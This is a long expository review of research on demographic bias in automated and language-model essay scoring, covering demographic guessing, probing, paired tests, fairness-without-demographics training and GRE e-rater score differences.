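| All | 33% | 34% |

The differences between groups mostly reflect the models' default guesses. GPT-4 tended to guess Asian and GPT-4o tended to guess white, whatever examples they received. Guessing from one essay would probably be harder still, since the models had five from the same group. Badola and colleagues note that developers train these models to avoid offending people, which may make them less likely to guess. This could help explain why GPT-4o so often answered "uncertain" about sex in the Monash study. A model's refusal to guess is therefore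 weak evidence that an essay contains no signs of the writer's group.

The ETS team then trained a small neural network to score essays, first on 10,875 student essays alone and then with generated essays added. They added only essays based on Asian, Black, Latino and "other" examples, and kept those with right guesses separate from those with wrong guesses. The table shows results for 2,000 other student essays. A positive SMD means that the machine gave higher scores than human raters did.

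| Generated essays added | Number added | QWK | Overall SMD | SMD for white writers | Range of SMDs across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| GPT-4, right guesses | about 1,250 | 0.826 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4, wrong guesses | about 2,760 | 0.829 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, right guesses | about 1,180 | 0.825 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
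| GPT-4o, wrong guesses | about 3,030 | 0.833 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The original engine overscored every group by a similar amount. The added essays lowered the SMD for all of them, including white writers, for whom the team had added none, and the differences between groups did not narrow. The added essays corrected a general tendency to score too high, but there is little sign that they reduced bias relative to human scores, although Badola and colleagues describe the result as reducing bias.

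This makes it easier to see why essays with wrong guesses could help. The engine learned from the generated essays and their assigned scores and did not need the guessed ethnicity. Even when the model guessed the wrong group, the examples came from the intended one, so the new essays could still imitate that group's writing. The team also requested each score from 1 to 6 equally often, which supplied more very weak and very strong essays than students usually write. The sets with wrong guesses were also more than twice as large as the sets with right ones.

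Badola and colleagues do not establish what caused the improvement. They had already generated more than 1,000 essays with each model from white students' examples, and adding those instead would be a useful control. If the SMD fell by as much, ethnicity would not explain the improvement. Repeated training runs would also help, because the team chose the best version of each engine using the same 2,000 essays it used to report the results, and a QWK gain of 0.007 could easily be due to chance.

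### Labels and scores from the same text

When a writer's group is guessed from the essay, the guess and the machine score depend on the same words, so a feature that affects both can make groups appear to differ when they do not. Guesses based on surnames can also be wrong, but for reasons unrelated to the essay.

Suppose 500 women and 500 men each write an essay, and half of each group write long ones. An engine scores long essays 0.20 standard deviations too high and short ones correctly, regardless of the writer's sex. A language model then guesses each writer's sex and tends to label long essays female.

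| Essays | Machine–human difference | Women labelled female | Men labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +0.20 | 200 of 250 | 150 of 250 |
| Short | 0 | 100 of 250 | 50 of 250 |

Women and men both have an average machine–human difference of +0.10, so the engine treats them alike. But 350 of the 500 essays labelled female are long, compared with only 150 of the 500 labelled male, which gives the labelled groups averages of +0.14 and +0.06. The auditor therefore wrongly concludes that the engine favours women by 0.08. Collecting more essays would only make the auditor more confident in that conclusion.

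The usual correction for wrong labels makes the error larger. Sixty per cent of the labels in each set are right, so random labelling errors would multiply the true difference by 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Dividing 0.08 by 0.2 gives a "corrected" difference of 0.40. The flaw can also make a real disadvantage look like an advantage. If the engine scored women 0.10 lower than men at every length, the audit would still show it favouring women by 0.06.

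Probabilities can avoid the problem if they are accurate for each kind of essay. Here the proxy is the whole text. If the raters and the engine see only the text, identical essays have the same expected machine–human difference regardless of who wrote them, so Chen and colleagues' condition for unbiased weighting holds. In the example, women wrote half the long essays and half the short ones, so a probability based on length should be 0.5 for every essay, and weighting by it gives no difference. A model that assigned 0.7 to long essays and 0.3 to short ones would estimate the overall share of women correctly but still produce the false difference of 0.08.

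An auditor therefore needs true labels for some essays to check the probabilities separately for long and short essays, and across other features that might affect the engine's errors. Labels from another collection help only if those features are related to sex in the same way there. Guessing from a different essay by the same student only partly solves the problem, because students who write one long essay tend to write others.

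### Encoded information and used information

Researchers testing a scoring engine can look inside the model instead of asking a language model to guess the writer's group. A neural network represents an essay as long lists of numbers, called its internal state, as it processes the text. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a trait, such as the writer's ethnicity, from those numbers. Kwako and Ormerod used this approach on an essay-scoring network. If the probe succeeds, the internal state encodes information about the trait, but the score may not depend on it.

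A model with only two internal numbers shows why. Let $h_1$ measure how well organized an essay is and $h_2$ measure how closely its English resembles a learner's. The model calculates the score as

$$\hat{s} = 3 + h_1 + 0 \times h_2.$$

A probe could use $h_2$ to guess the writer's language background, perhaps very accurately. Changing $h_2$ would never change the score.

Real networks also encode information they do not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, but probes identified the tense of new sentences about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The probes did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations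 the networks started with. Most neural essay scorers also start from a model trained on general text, so they may also encode signs of group identity that play no role in scoring. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found race, sex and age encoded in networks trained for seemingly unrelated tasks, even when the training data was balanced between groups.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar separation in the language model Mistral-7B when it predicted how different groups would answer opinion surveys. Parts of the model's internal state reflected real differences of opinion between groups, but replacing the whole demographic description in the instructions changed the predictions by less than 2 per cent of their error.

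### Removing the information

To find out whether a score depends on group information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see whether the score changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed one such test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe to find the direction in the model's internal state that best predicted a property, removed that direction, and repeated this until a simple probe did no better than guessing the most common answer. They then let the model finish its task.

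Their results for BERT show why a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information. A probe could identify whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at about 94 per cent. Removing detailed parts of speech, such as types of noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing something specific to parts of speech.

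A gentler version moves every text to a neutral point between the groups. If $u$ is the direction that separates two groups, scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the midpoint between their averages along it, the new internal state is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u.$$

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this method on language models screening job applicants. With realistic job details in the instructions, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Neutralizing the race and sex directions usually reduced the differences to under 1 per cent, so the decisions had depended on information along those directions.

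For essays, a researcher could find the direction with labelled essays from PERSUADE, comparing writers with similar human scores so that the direction does not simply separate strong writing from weak. The researcher would then rescore a new set of labelled essays with that direction neutralized. If $M$ and $M'$ are the machine scores before and after, the effect on the gap between groups A and B is

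$$(\bar{M}'_B - \bar{M}_B) - (\bar{M}'_A - \bar{M}_A).$$

A change much larger than random directions produce would be evidence that the scores depended on the information. The test requires access to the model's internal state, so a testing agency could run it on its own engine, but an outside user could not do so on GPT-4o.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) found in *Inside the Scorer* that random directions are not a strict enough control. They had 25 language models score answers from an English test for university students in Taiwan. The models' internal states had partly separate directions for rubric criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, at least on the longer tasks. When an answer had damaged grammar, pushing the internal state along the grammar direction raised its score. Pushing along the direction for a different criterion raised it almost as much, with a difference of less than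 2 per cent of the effect. The models agreed only modestly with human raters, so a scoring engine in actual use might behave differently. Still, a researcher who neutralizes an ethnicity direction should also neutralize directions for spelling, length and overall quality, to check that the effect is specific to ethnicity.

Language background is especially hard to isolate because its signs include grammatical errors, which raters are supposed to penalize. Removing its influence on scores could narrow the gap between groups simply by making the engine worse at detecting those errors. The same ambiguity arises when researchers know each writer's true group. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined 12,100 essays by speakers of 11 languages and found that the model's scores varied with first language even among writers in the same broad proficiency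 band. This could reflect bias or real differences in proficiency within each band. Researchers would need the original, more detailed human scores or a second human rating of each essay to tell which.

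## Tests that need no demographic data

Anyone who can submit essays to a scoring engine can run a paired test. The tester submits two versions of an essay that differ in one respect, such as a name, and compares the scores. The test needs no information about real students because the tester creates the difference.

Quinn (2022) ran a paired test on teachers, using a second-grader's story. In one version the writer's brother was called Connor, and in the other Dashawn, a name more common among Black Americans. According to The Hechinger Report, 35 per cent of teachers judged the Connor version to be at grade level or above, compared with about 30 per cent for the Dashawn version.

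### Measuring the effect of one change

If $M_i(a)$ and $M_i(b)$ are the machine scores for two versions of essay $i$, the average effect of the change across $n$ essays is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[M_i(b) - M_i(a)\right].$$

Increases and decreases can cancel in this average, so testers may also report the flip rate, the share of pairs where the change alters a decision, such as whether an essay passes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to language models that assess call-centre workers. It treats consistent differences as evidence of "attribute sensitivity" rather than proof that the attribute causes unfair treatment.

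A language model may give the same essay different scores on different runs, so each version of an essay needs several runs. Earlier essays in a conversation can also affect later scores, and *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) recommends grading each submission in a separate session.

Rescoring one essay many times is a poor substitute for testing many essays. Suppose the effect of the change varies between essays with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and repeated scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $r$ scores for each version, the standard error of the average effect is

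$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nr}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points and $\sigma$ is 5 points on a 100-point scale, scoring both versions of one essay 50 times each gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Scoring both versions of 50 essays once each takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 1.0 points.

### Stated identity

A tester can describe the writer in the instructions and leave the essay unchanged. Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac did this with ChatGPT 3.5, varying the student's race, social class and type of school. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, reports that scores were higher when race was mentioned than when no description was given, but were similar for students described as Black and White. Scores differed substantially between students described as low-income or attending public schools and those described as affluent and attending elite private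 schools.

Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024) found in *Racist or just biased?* that the word "Black" raised scores, while "attended an inner-city school" lowered them. They suspect, but cannot prove, that OpenAI had trained the model not to penalize an explicit mention of race. The school description could suggest poverty or low achievement as well as race, so the test cannot show which association lowered the score.

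In *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) put a racial cue inside the essay itself. They wrote a short passage about preparing to study, in which the student listens to either rap or classical music. Five models scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale. After readers objected that classical music might suggest learning rather than race, the team repeated the test with country music, which Americans also tend to associate with white listeners.

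| Model | Classical | Rap, first test | Country | Rap, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 82.80 | 83.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 78.29 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 83.90 | 85.06 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 80.79 | 80.47 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 79.76 | 81.42 |

All five models scored the classical version higher, but only GPT-4 Turbo's difference of 1.74 points was statistically significant. The effect disappeared with country music. GPT-4o's average for the rap version also rose by 1.56 points between the two tests, more than its original gap of 1.20 points between classical and rap. These results are weak evidence of racial bias in scoring, especially as they come from a single passage. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes another one-essay demonstration, in which ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the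 instructions called the student "White" instead of "Black".

A paired test that finds no difference can also mislead. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, eight models each graded two sets of maths answers 30 times. Both sets had four of six answers right. One mentioned an expensive supermarket, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other a discount store, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the second set 10.2 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. Five models showed no difference because they gave both sets full marks every time, so the test could not show whether they would penalize one student's mistakes more heavily than another's.

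Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, tested whether names in essays by learners of Swedish change the proficiency level that a model assigns. They put each of 80 Swedish, Finnish, Anglo-American and Arabic names into seven essays, making 560 versions. Neither a feature model nor a fine-tuned BERT model gave any essay a different level when the name changed. This is reassuring about BERT, which assigned the right level to 66 per cent of ordinary test essays, but less so about the feature model, which was right for only 25 per cent. Seven essays is also a very small sample. If names affected the level of one essay in three, a test of seven would miss the effect about 6 per cent of the time.

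### Scores for 652 adolescents with and without demographic information

The largest of these experiments, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, was presented at a conference in March 2026. It used writing by real students, 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 who had taken part in a mental health trial. The researchers joined each student's three short responses into one text. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored it out of 100 under four conditions: the text alone, with the student's demographic information, with a rubric, and with both.

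The trial recorded characteristics such as ethnicity and gender, but not socioeconomic status or religion, so the researchers simulated those two. Results for the simulated characteristics can show how a model responds to a stated label, but not how it scores students who are actually poor or who belong to a particular religion.

Across the experiment, demographic information raised scores by an estimated 2.2 points and the rubric lowered them by 3.0. Scores given with both did not differ significantly from scores given for the text alone. The next table shows the average score change for several groups when the researchers added demographic information without a rubric.

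| Group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| White | +1.73 |
| Latino | +1.75 |
| Mixed race | +2.16 |
| Transgender and gender-diverse | +2.16 |
| Lesbian, gay, bisexual, queer and related identities | +1.65 |

White students' scores rose almost exactly as much as Latino students' scores, so most of the increase looks like general leniency. The researchers suggest instead that newer models may overcorrect by inflating scores for marginalized groups. The changes for Black and Asian students were not statistically significant, but this does not show that they differed from the change for white students, which would require comparing the changes directly. A useful control would add equally long but irrelevant information, such as each student's favourite colour, to see whether any personal detail raises scores.

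The Hechinger Report points out that teachers are unlikely to tell an AI system a student's race as explicitly as researchers do. If they might, the simplest safeguard is to leave it out. Doing so matters for comments as well as scores, because *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that language models worded their feedback on the same essays differently when the stated student attributes changed.

### Demographic information as training data

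A developer can also supply demographic information while training a scoring model. This requires essays labelled with demographic data, but it addresses the same concern about how a scorer uses a writer's identity. Ch'ng and Chua trained two versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on ASAP 2.0. One received the essay and its prompt, while the other also received the student's sex, ethnicity, economic status, disability status and English-learner status as text before the essay.

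The added information reduced QWK from 0.727 to 0.656. The researchers also ran 19 tests of whether the difference between machine and human scores varied between pairs of groups. The essay-only model passed 15, and the model with the added information passed 12. The three additional failures concerned sex, economic status and English-learner status.

Ch'ng and Chua conclude that demographic information made the scoring more biased and inflated marginalized groups' scores in particular. The next table, calculated from their group averages, shows how the score gaps changed. Scores run from 1 to 6, and the first group in each pair has the higher average.

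| Groups compared | Human score gap | Essay-only model | Model with demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without and with disabilities | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Other students and English learners | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Not disadvantaged and disadvantaged | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| White and Black | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Girls and boys | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Every gap became smaller and moved further from the human one, which suggests that a less accurate model was predicting scores closer to the middle. If the model had learned each group's average human score, its gaps should have moved closer to the human ones. Both models also scored every group too high on average. With demographic data, the machine–human difference was +0.40 for students with disabilities and +0.23 for other students. For boys and girls it was +0.25 and +0.23, a tiny gap that still failed the significance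 test.

Accuracy may have fallen because the researchers chose the training settings using the essay-only model, and because the demographic text left less room for the essay in each passage the model could read. Training a third model with the demographic labels shuffled between students would show whether the information itself mattered.

### Writing style

Scoring engines in large tests normally receive no description of the writer, so tests that change the writing itself are often more relevant. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay prompts. They then made three new versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, scored all 240 answers from 1 to 10.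 The researchers instructed both models to judge only content and not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English.

Both models penalized every kind of change to the essays:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six essay penalties were statistically significant. The only significant penalty in maths and programming was the 0.40 points Qwen took off for non-native phrasing in maths. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast to essay scoring being more subjective. That is plausible, but both models gave most maths answers nearly full marks, which left little room for differences to appear.

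The essay results are good evidence that an instruction to ignore style does not work reliably. It is less clear how much of the penalty was unfair, because rewriting an argument informally can also make it less precise. The researchers assigned one human score to each question rather than having independent raters score every version.

On an ordinary writing test, some of the penalty may be legitimate. Suppose an essay contains the sentence "My brother is usually at work after school, so he has no time for clubs." A tester changes it to "My brother be at work after school, so he ain't got no time for clubs." The new sentence follows the grammar of African American English, in which "be" here describes something that happens regularly. Its meaning is the same. If the tester changes the whole essay in this way, the scores might be:

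| Rubric category | Raters, original | Raters, dialect | Engine, original | Engine, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas, out of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard English conventions, out of 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

In this paired test, the engine takes two points off the dialect version, but the rubric justifies only one of them. The point lost for ideas is construct-irrelevant, because the argument did not change. A tester who saw only the total scores could mistake the whole drop for bias. The raters need to know the dialect well, since raters who misunderstand it may also lower the ideas score. A paired test cannot settle whether the exam should reward standard English at all, because that is a decision about the exam's purpose.

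Artificial edits may not resemble students' writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that computer-generated versions of the dialect underestimate its effect in real use. Starting from real examples, the researchers found that all six language models they tested preferred continuations in standard American English, and that grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. Edits can also exaggerate informality, as in one of Jadhav and colleagues' maths answers, which includes "u gotta" and "boom". Few students would write a whole exam essay that way.

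Even a realistic edit gives only the effect of a feature when it occurs. If the feature changes scores by $\delta$ and appears in shares $q_A$ and $q_B$ of two groups' essays, it contributes

$$\delta\,(q_B - q_A)$$

to the difference between the groups' average scores, provided the effect is the same in both. A penalty of 1.2 points for informal language would lower group B's average by 0.12 points relative to group A's if 30 per cent of group B's essays and 20 per cent of group A's were informal. If the shares were equal, it would contribute nothing. Finding those shares requires labelled essays or a sample from each group.

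### Training that protects unknown groups

Paired tests find only the problems a tester thinks to check for. Another approach changes training so that the model cannot achieve a low average error by scoring most essays well and a minority badly. Standard training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between the machine and human scores, and a small group has little influence on that average.

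Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to do well under the worst of many possible reweightings of the training examples. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, but must choose $\alpha$, the smallest group share to protect. Their method permits a distance of up to $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ from the original mix of examples, so protecting a smaller group means training for more extreme reweighting.

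As a simplified example, suppose an engine matches the human score on 700 of 1,000 essays, misses by one point on 240 and by two points on 60. The average squared error is 0.48 across all the essays and 2.8 across the 100 with the largest errors. No group that wrote at least 100 of the essays can have an average above 2.8, whoever its members are, so reducing that 2.8 lowers the limit for all such groups.

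Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, argue that DRO may concentrate on unusual examples with unreliable labels. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), looks for recognizable types of example with high losses. It trains two models together: a learner that makes the predictions and an adversary that decides which examples deserve more weight. For essay scoring, the steps would be:

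1. The learner scores a batch of $n$ essays, and the program calculates each essay's loss from its human score.
2. The adversary receives the essay's features and human score, and gives the essay a value $f_i$ between 0 and 1. It learns to give high values where the learner's losses are high.
3. The program converts each value into a weight, $\lambda_i = 1 + n f_i / \sum_j f_j$. Every essay keeps a weight of at least 1.
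4. The learner adjusts itself to reduce the weighted loss.
5. The adversary adjusts its values to increase the weighted loss, and the process repeats.

Suppose that in a batch of ten essays, the two shortest have a loss of 1.0 each and the other eight have a loss of 0.2 each. The short essays account for 56 per cent of the total loss. If the adversary assigns a value of 0.9 to each short essay and 0.1 to each of the others, their weights are about 4.5 and 1.4. The short essays then account for 80 per cent of the weighted loss, so training puts more emphasis on reducing their errors.

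Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on predictions of income, law school admission and reoffending. They removed demographic features from the data and used group labels only to evaluate the results. ARL improved accuracy for the worst-served groups on several data sets and overall accuracy on two of the three. There appear to be few, if any, published tests of ARL or DRO on essay scores, even from 2025 and 2026. PERSUADE would suit such a test, because a developer could train without its demographic labels and then use them to check the results for each group.

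### When rating errors attract the weight

Essay scores are a hard case for these methods because human raters often disagree. Suppose an engine gives the true score to 900 essays by group A but underscores each of 100 essays by group B by 0.4 points. The human scores are one point too high on 5 per cent of each group's essays, one point too low on another 5 per cent, and correct on the rest.

| Essays | Number | Squared machine–human difference |
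|---|---|---|
| Group B, human score too high | 5 | 1.96 |
| Group A, human score too high or too low | 90 | 1.00 |
| Group B, human score too low | 5 | 0.36 |
| Group B, human score correct | 90 | 0.16 |
| Group A, human score correct | 810 | 0 |

The 100 essays with the largest losses are the 100 that the raters got wrong. Only ten percent of them belong to group B, the same as its share of all the essays. A method that concentrates on the worst tenth would push the engine to copy the raters' mistakes and would give no extra weight to the 90 correctly rated group B essays that show the real problem.

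Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) offers some protection against random rating errors, because they are hard to predict from the text and a simple adversary cannot single out individual essays. But the adversary also receives the human score, and engines tend to make larger errors on very high and very low scores. The adversary can therefore learn to give more weight to essays with extreme scores, regardless of who wrote them. Lahoti and colleagues found that ARL performed worse when the labels were noisy, and they warn that a more complex adversary may fit outliers.

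A second human score can separate the engine's error from the raters'. If the two raters' errors are independent of each other and of the engine's score, the product

$$(M-H_1)(M-H_2)$$

averages to $(M-T)^2$, the squared difference from the true score. In the example it would average 0.16 for group B and zero for group A. The product is too erratic to judge a single essay, but it can show whether a whole type of essay has a real scoring problem.

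### Grouping essays by scoring error

An agency that cannot retrain its engine can still search the errors for patterns. An analyst trains a simple model on essays the engine has not seen, to predict the difference between machine and human scores from features such as length, spelling, prompt and sentence structure. A decision tree works well here because it divides essays into types that people can describe. The analyst might find, for example, that the engine scores short essays with many spelling errors 0.35 standard deviations lower than human raters do. The human score should not be one of the features, because including it would create the same false differences as matching students on human scores.

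The analyst then needs to measure the difference again on new essays. Suppose a tree divides 500 essays into 20 types of 25 each, and machine and human scores correlate at 0.8. Even if the engine treats every type alike, the largest of the 20 average differences between machine and human scores will typically be about 0.27 standard deviations by chance. New essays remove this bias because they were not used to pick the type with the largest difference.

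Texas already uses a related method when it sends essays with low predicted agreement to human raters. This can protect students whose group nobody has recorded, but it does not show which groups they belong to. The short, misspelled essays might come mainly from English learners, students with disabilities or students who ran out of time. A district with the relevant records can check who wrote them and calculate the average difference between machine and human scores for each group, including the essays that the engine scored accurately.

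## Differences by ethnicity and sex in human scores and early scoring engines

Most scoring engines learn from human scores, so they also learn to predict any gap between groups in those scores. The GRE, an admission test for US graduate schools, has some of the best-documented gaps. Its writing section has two essays. In the issue essay, test takers defend a position on a general topic, and in the argument essay they assess someone else's reasoning. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, collected ETS's research on the test, including these score gaps for 2007, in standard deviations:

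| GRE section | White minus Black | White minus Hispanic | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Quantitative | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Writing | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Human raters determined all the reported writing scores. By 2012 the three writing gaps had hardly changed, at 0.83, 0.41 and 0.06.

Girls in US schools write better than boys by most measures. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students across the country, last published writing results for 2011. Girls averaged 19 points more than boys in grade 8 and 14 points more in grade 12, on a scale from 0 to 300, according to the Nation's Report Card's *Summary of Major Findings*. They led in every ethnic group for which the Nation's Report Card gives results by sex. Using three decades of NAEP results, *Gender differences in reading and writing achievement*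 (2019) put the girls' lead in writing at 0.55 standard deviations by grade 12.

In schools, the ethnic gaps were larger than the gap by sex. In grade 12, NAEP averages were 159 for white students, 134 for Hispanic students and 130 for Black students. The white–Black gap of 29 points was about twice the gap between girls and boys. Education Week (2012) reported that 35 per cent of white twelfth-graders wrote proficiently, compared with 11 per cent of Hispanic and 9 per cent of Black twelfth-graders. On the GRE, the white–Black gap was more than ten times the gap by sex, and men scored slightly higher than women.

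These figures are old, but no newer national ones exist. The federal statistics agency tested writing again in 2017, on tablets instead of laptops. Students using tablets scored lower, and NCES's *2017 Writing* explains that the agency could not tell how much of the drop came from the device. The agency never released the results, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Education Week (2025) reported that the next writing test, planned for 2032, had been cancelled. The National Assessment Governing Board (2026) has since restored some cancelled tests, but its announcement does not mention writing. Girls' lead in writing may have shrunk in the meantime. Chalkbeat (2026) reported that nine-year-old boys have caught up with girls in reading for the first time on record, mainly because girls' scores fell.

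### Who takes the test and what depends on it

NAEP samples from all students in a grade, while people who take the GRE have chosen to apply to graduate school. This self-selection can shrink a gap between groups. Suppose writing skill has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, boys average 0 and girls average 0.55, and everyone above 1 later takes an admission test. About 33 per cent of the girls and 16 per cent of the boys take it, so two thirds of the test takers are women. The women average 1.65 and the men 1.53. The gap falls from 0.55 to about 0.13 on the original scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation among the test takers, whose scores vary less.

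Women made up 64 per cent of US GRE test takers in 2009, but applying the same threshold of writing skill to both sexes cannot put men ahead without some other difference, such as women with moderate skill being likelier to apply than men with the same skill. The GRE essays may also reward different abilities from the NAEP essays, which include personal narratives. The direction of the sex difference varies even among admission tests. *Gender and Ethnic Group Differences on the GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* reports that on the 1994 essays of the GMAT, a business-school admission test, women outscored men among white, African American and Hispanic test takers, while men outscored women among Asian Americans.

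Selection may also help explain why the white–Hispanic gap is half the white–Black gap on the GRE but nearly as large on the grade 12 NAEP. The GRE figures by ethnicity cover US citizens, while NAEP's Hispanic average includes many students who are still learning English.

A gap can also change when different people start taking a test. Between 2009 and 2012, the number of GRE test takers in China, Hong Kong, Korea and Taiwan rose by about half. The gap between their writing scores and those of US test takers grew from 1.05 to 1.26 standard deviations. Frédéric Robin of ETS, who reported the figures, thought the changing population might have contributed.

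People also try harder when a score matters, and some groups' effort changes more than others'. Attali, Neeman and Schlosser (2011) compared performance on the real GRE and on a section that did not count. The difference was larger for men than for women, and larger for white test takers than for Asian, Black and Hispanic test takers. The gaps favouring men over women, and white over Black or Hispanic test takers, are therefore larger when the stakes are high. NAEP results have no consequences for individual students, so part of the girls' lead could reflect boys' lower effort.

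### Evidence on rater bias

The professional standards that ETS followed treat a score gap as a reason to look for bias, but not as proof of it. The rest of the GRE offers a rough check. Raters play no part in scoring the verbal and quantitative sections, yet the white–Black gap is larger there than in writing. Some of that difference arises because chance error makes essay scores vary more, which reduces a gap measured in standard deviations. If the writing scores had a reliability of 0.75, for example, the gap in true scores would be

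$$\frac{0.85}{\sqrt{0.75}} \approx 0.98$$

standard deviations, about the same as in the other sections. Rater prejudice is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the writing gap. It could still contribute, since multiple-choice questions can have biases of their own and the sections measure different skills.

Raters on large tests normally don't see the writer's name, which removes the kind of cue that affected teachers in Quinn's experiment. They can still react to dialect or unfamiliar organization. ETS lists severity and leniency among the common rater errors, meaning that some raters consistently score low and others high. If a testing company assigns essays at random, a rater who is harsh with everyone affects all groups alike. Group bias arises when raters mark down features that the test isn't meant to measure and that are more common in one group's writing.

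ETS researchers tested the GRE essay topics for differential item functioning by comparing groups of test takers with similar scores on a combination of the verbal section and the other essay. No topic showed a large enough difference by sex or ethnicity for them to remove it. This is good evidence that individual topics did not strongly favour one group, but this kind of matching can hide a penalty that raters apply to both essays.

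The Learning Agency reports that the raters of ASAP 2.0 had anti-bias training but still gave Asian and Pacific Islander students slightly higher scores than Black students on average. It suggests that unequal schooling may account for some of the gap. Researchers could separate the effects of schooling and rater bias with a paired test of dialect, but not by comparing group averages.

### The e-rater studies

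ETS's e-rater is a feature-based engine that measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organization. ETS introduced it on the GRE in 2007, but only as a check score, which ETS uses to decide whether an essay needs another human rater and does not count towards the result. This restricted role limited the harm from the differences described here.

ETS knew about some of these differences early on. A 1999 study found that e-rater gave Chinese speakers higher scores than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) tested models for the GRE in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts AES NLP* and found overall SMDs of only 0.01 for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays. But the SMD reached +0.60 for test takers in China on issue essays and −0.18 for African American test takers on argument essays.

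Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found the same two exceptions. On issue essays, test takers in mainland China averaged 3.29 from human raters and 3.74 from e-rater. On argument essays, African American men and women averaged 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. Agreement statistics did little to reveal these differences. In every group by sex and ethnicity they examined, e-rater's scores on issue essays correlated more closely with a human rater's scores than two human raters' scores did with each other.

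ETS researchers then repeated the comparison with essays from July 2009 to February 2010. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) later published this work in full in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. The next table gives an early version of their results for issue essays.

| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
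| China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| American Indian | 771 | 3.29 | 3.28 | −0.03 |

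A positive figure in the last column means that e-rater scored higher. The original table labels this column as human minus e-rater, but the averages show that it is e-rater minus human.

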